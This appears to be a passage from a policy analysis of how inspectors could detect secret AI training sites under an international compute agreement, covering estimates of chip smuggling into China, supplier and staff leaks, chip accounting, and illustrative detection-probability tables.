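Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. Separately, it used the number of Chinese sellers and how much each one sells to get an estimate of 700,000. The two ranges overlap substantially, which is reassuring, though both depend on guesses.

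The most important guess is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes that 25 percent of all smuggled chips are, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That figure includes cases discovered long after the chips had gone. For example, Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal his earlier shipments. Such discoveries help estimate the total but give no warning about chips that are already in China.

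In a worse case of late discovery, the Chinese company Huawei bought over two million advanced chip dies through shell companies before the US government found out, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do a processor's computing.

Smuggled chips could help fill a secret site. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill five of Abilene's buildings by the median estimate and two by the low estimate. They therefore probably provide more computing power than the secret project has in *AI 2040*. They would be only about 0.3 percent of the world's total in 2029, but that is still slightly more than the scenario assumes.

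The chips are spread among many owners. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and Epoch AI lists single deals of a few thousand. A government that wanted 500,000 would have to collect them from many owners, some of whom would probably talk. But selling these chips is legal in China, so the owners aren't hiding from Beijing, and the government could find many of them if it tried.

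Under the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, a secret project would not need to collect chips over time. About 80 H100s can exceed that limit within a year, so an ordinary order of 200 would be more than enough.

### Suppliers and staff

Building a secret site also requires purchases that satellites can't see. The most suspicious buyer is probably one with nowhere to put the chips it orders. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that couldn't have stored or used it all, and that the front company then passed much of it on to China. Anyone who compared the front company's orders with its data centers could have seen the mismatch.

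Nvidia sometimes makes this comparison itself. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 reached China. In another case, Nvidia inspected the site because the order was large, at $120 million, yet Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among the suspected diversions. The owner can still move chips after an inspection on delivery day.

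Orders for other equipment can also reveal a project. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*, Chinese factories make most or all of the world's supply of many critical data center components, and customers often wait years for them. China might therefore notice a secret American project from its orders long before anyone cleared land. The United States is less likely to notice a Chinese project this way, because the project could buy most of its equipment in China.

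The staff may be the hardest part of a secret project to keep quiet. Suppose 1,000 people know what a secret site is for, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is then 63 percent. If only 100 people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence each other, but the example shows why a careful cheater would limit how many people know the site's purpose, for instance by telling electricians that they were wiring an ordinary data center.

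Secrecy also gets harder over time. One reader of AI Futures Project argued that hidden computing would probably shrink over the years, because new managers and engineers keep joining and one of them may object. Owners might be tempted to sell chips to a government buyback program, and intelligence agencies would keep collecting evidence. These pressures would help more against a ten-year project than against a four-month conversion.

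### A hidden building filled with declared chips

A cheater could also combine two routes by constructing a hidden building and filling it with chips from declared sites. The cheater would not need to smuggle or secretly manufacture chips, but inspectors could notice either the construction or the removal of the chips.

Constructing a new building leaves a long window for detection, and converting an existing one leaves a shorter window, but the chips don't have to move until the end. In Memphis, xAI started training 19 days after the first rack arrived, so a cheater could leave the declared chips where they were until about three weeks before training.

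Chip accounting would reveal the theft, but how early would depend on how often inspectors counted. Suppose they visit every 90 days and the cheater removes 100,000 H100s the day after a visit. If the new site is running 19 days later, it has 70 days before the next count, enough for about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a quarter of the loosest limit. With a weekly count, inspectors would notice at least 12 days before the chips were running. Cameras could alert them the same day, because removing 100,000 chips would mean moving about 1,560 racks at Colossus's density.

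The declared site would also use about 150 megawatts less electricity. The owner could hide the drop by wasting power, perhaps with heaters, but would then have to explain the heaters to any inspector.

Diverting chips more slowly might be harder to detect. If chips last about five years, a campus with a million of them would retire 200,000 a year. An owner who secretly kept a quarter of the retired chips working would gain 50,000 extra chips each year. Inspectors should therefore insist on seeing the dead chips and, ideally, on watching them being crushed.

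A cheater would do best to take chips before the first count, when no list exists to show that they are missing. Negotiations would give notice that the count was coming. According to IFP, American plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, leaked nearly six months before the rules took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Talks on an AI agreement could easily last longer than six months, so the first count should start from factory and sales records rather than from the chips that owners choose to show.

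A cheater who has to hide both a building and missing chips is easier to catch, because inspectors could notice either one. If inspectors had a 60 percent chance of noticing the building and an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the missing chips, they would have an 80 percent chance of noticing at least one in time.

### A comparison with invented odds

A simple model shows how much the speed of the work matters. Suppose inspectors have the same chance *p* of finding and confirming a secret site in each month of work. The chance that they succeed within *n* months is:

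**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The table applies this to a new build that takes 18 months and a conversion that takes 4, with monthly detection chances of 10 and 3 percent. These chances are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Route | Monthly chance | Found before completion | Found with 3 months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| New build, 18 months | 10% | 85% | 79% |
| Conversion, 4 months | 10% | 34% | 10% |
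| New build, 18 months | 3% | 42% | 37% |
| Conversion, 4 months | 3% | 11% | 3% |
| Switching | Any | 0% | 0% |

Governments need time to respond, so the last column matters more. Requiring three spare months barely changes the odds of finding the new build, because inspectors still have 15 months, but it leaves them only the first month to find the conversion.

Better inspectors can't easily make up for this. To find 85 percent of conversions before completion, they would need about a 38 percent chance of finding a project each month, instead of 10 percent. To find 79 percent with three months to spare, they would need a 79 percent chance in the first month, when the only visible sign might be a new road.

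For switching, improving the monthly chance makes no difference, because there is no work for outsiders to see beforehand.

### Why the monthly chance isn't constant

A real new data center is much easier to recognize near the end of construction. At Abilene, the chillers appeared three to eight months before the chips started running, and until then the site could have been something other than a data center.

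If the monthly chance is instead 2 percent for the first 12 months and 25 percent for the last 6, inspectors still find 86 percent of new builds before completion, almost the same as in the simple model. But they find only 67 percent with three months to spare, compared with 79 percent in the simple model. If governments need six months to respond, inspectors find only 22 percent in time, compared with 72 percent. The simple model is therefore too optimistic about early warning, even when its total is roughly right.

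The chances of detection in different months aren't independent. If analysts mistake a site for a warehouse in March, they will probably make the same mistake in April. Suppose half of all secret sites are so well hidden that inspectors never find them, while the other half have a 20 percent chance of discovery each month. The average monthly chance at the start is 10 percent, but inspectors find only 49 percent of 18-month builds before completion, rather than the 85 percent they would find if every site had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery each month.

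This casts serious doubt on the table's most encouraging number. Waiting longer improves the odds of detection only if the later months bring new evidence, such as an equipment order, a defector or a row of chillers. Syria's reactor, for example, stayed unidentified for years until foreign agencies obtained photographs of it.

The monthly chance of detection also depends on the project's size. It might be well below 3 percent for a 6-megawatt conversion and well above 10 percent for a gigawatt campus in open country. Because the biggest projects usually need new buildings, the table probably understates the difference between new construction and conversion.

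### Cheaters can choose a different route

A sensible cheater would also consider these odds and choose the least visible route that provides enough computing power. This limits what better construction monitoring can achieve. Suppose better satellites raise the chance of finding a new build in time from 79 to 95 percent. A cheater who needs only 5,000 chips was going to convert a factory anyway, so the satellites would make no difference. One who had planned a new build might instead switch chips at a declared site, and outsiders would get less warning than before.

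The chip trade offers some evidence that people adapt in this way. In late 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought smuggling into China was still fairly small. The United States had just tightened its export rules, and smuggling grew over the next two years. In April 2025, the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The Financial Times found that smugglers had moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips by July. Epoch AI thinks changes in the rules explain part of the growth. Chinese companies can also often rent chips legally in other countries.

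But the methods that are harder to detect have limits. Half a million H100-equivalents would need roughly 580 megawatts if the chips were like Abilene's, and hardly any empty building has that much power. The cheater could split them among 100 sites of 5,000 each, but even if each site had a 1 percent chance of being discovered, independent of the others, outsiders would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

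Monitoring construction is therefore still worthwhile if it forces cheaters to settle for less computing power or accept the risk of running many sites. It is less useful against repurposing declared data centers, because a single declared campus can hold more than 500,000 H100-equivalents. But inspectors know where that campus is, and an agreement can give them the right to enter it.

Hidden chips also wear out. If every factory sends its new chips only to monitored sites, a cheater can't replace the ones that fail. A reader of AI Futures Project believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If a cheater started with 500,000 chips and 100,000 failed each year, 300,000 would be left after two years and almost none after five. The five-year figure is a guess, and a patient cheater could make the chips last longer by running them gently.

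The rest of the world would meanwhile get better hardware. If computing per watt keeps improving by a third each year, new chips will do about four times as much with the same electricity after five years. Better algorithms would help the cheater, however, because they let old chips train more capable models. Aging chips would be a serious obstacle to the decade-long project in *AI 2040*, but a cheater who only wanted to pass 10²⁷ FLOP with 500,000 chips would finish in two months.
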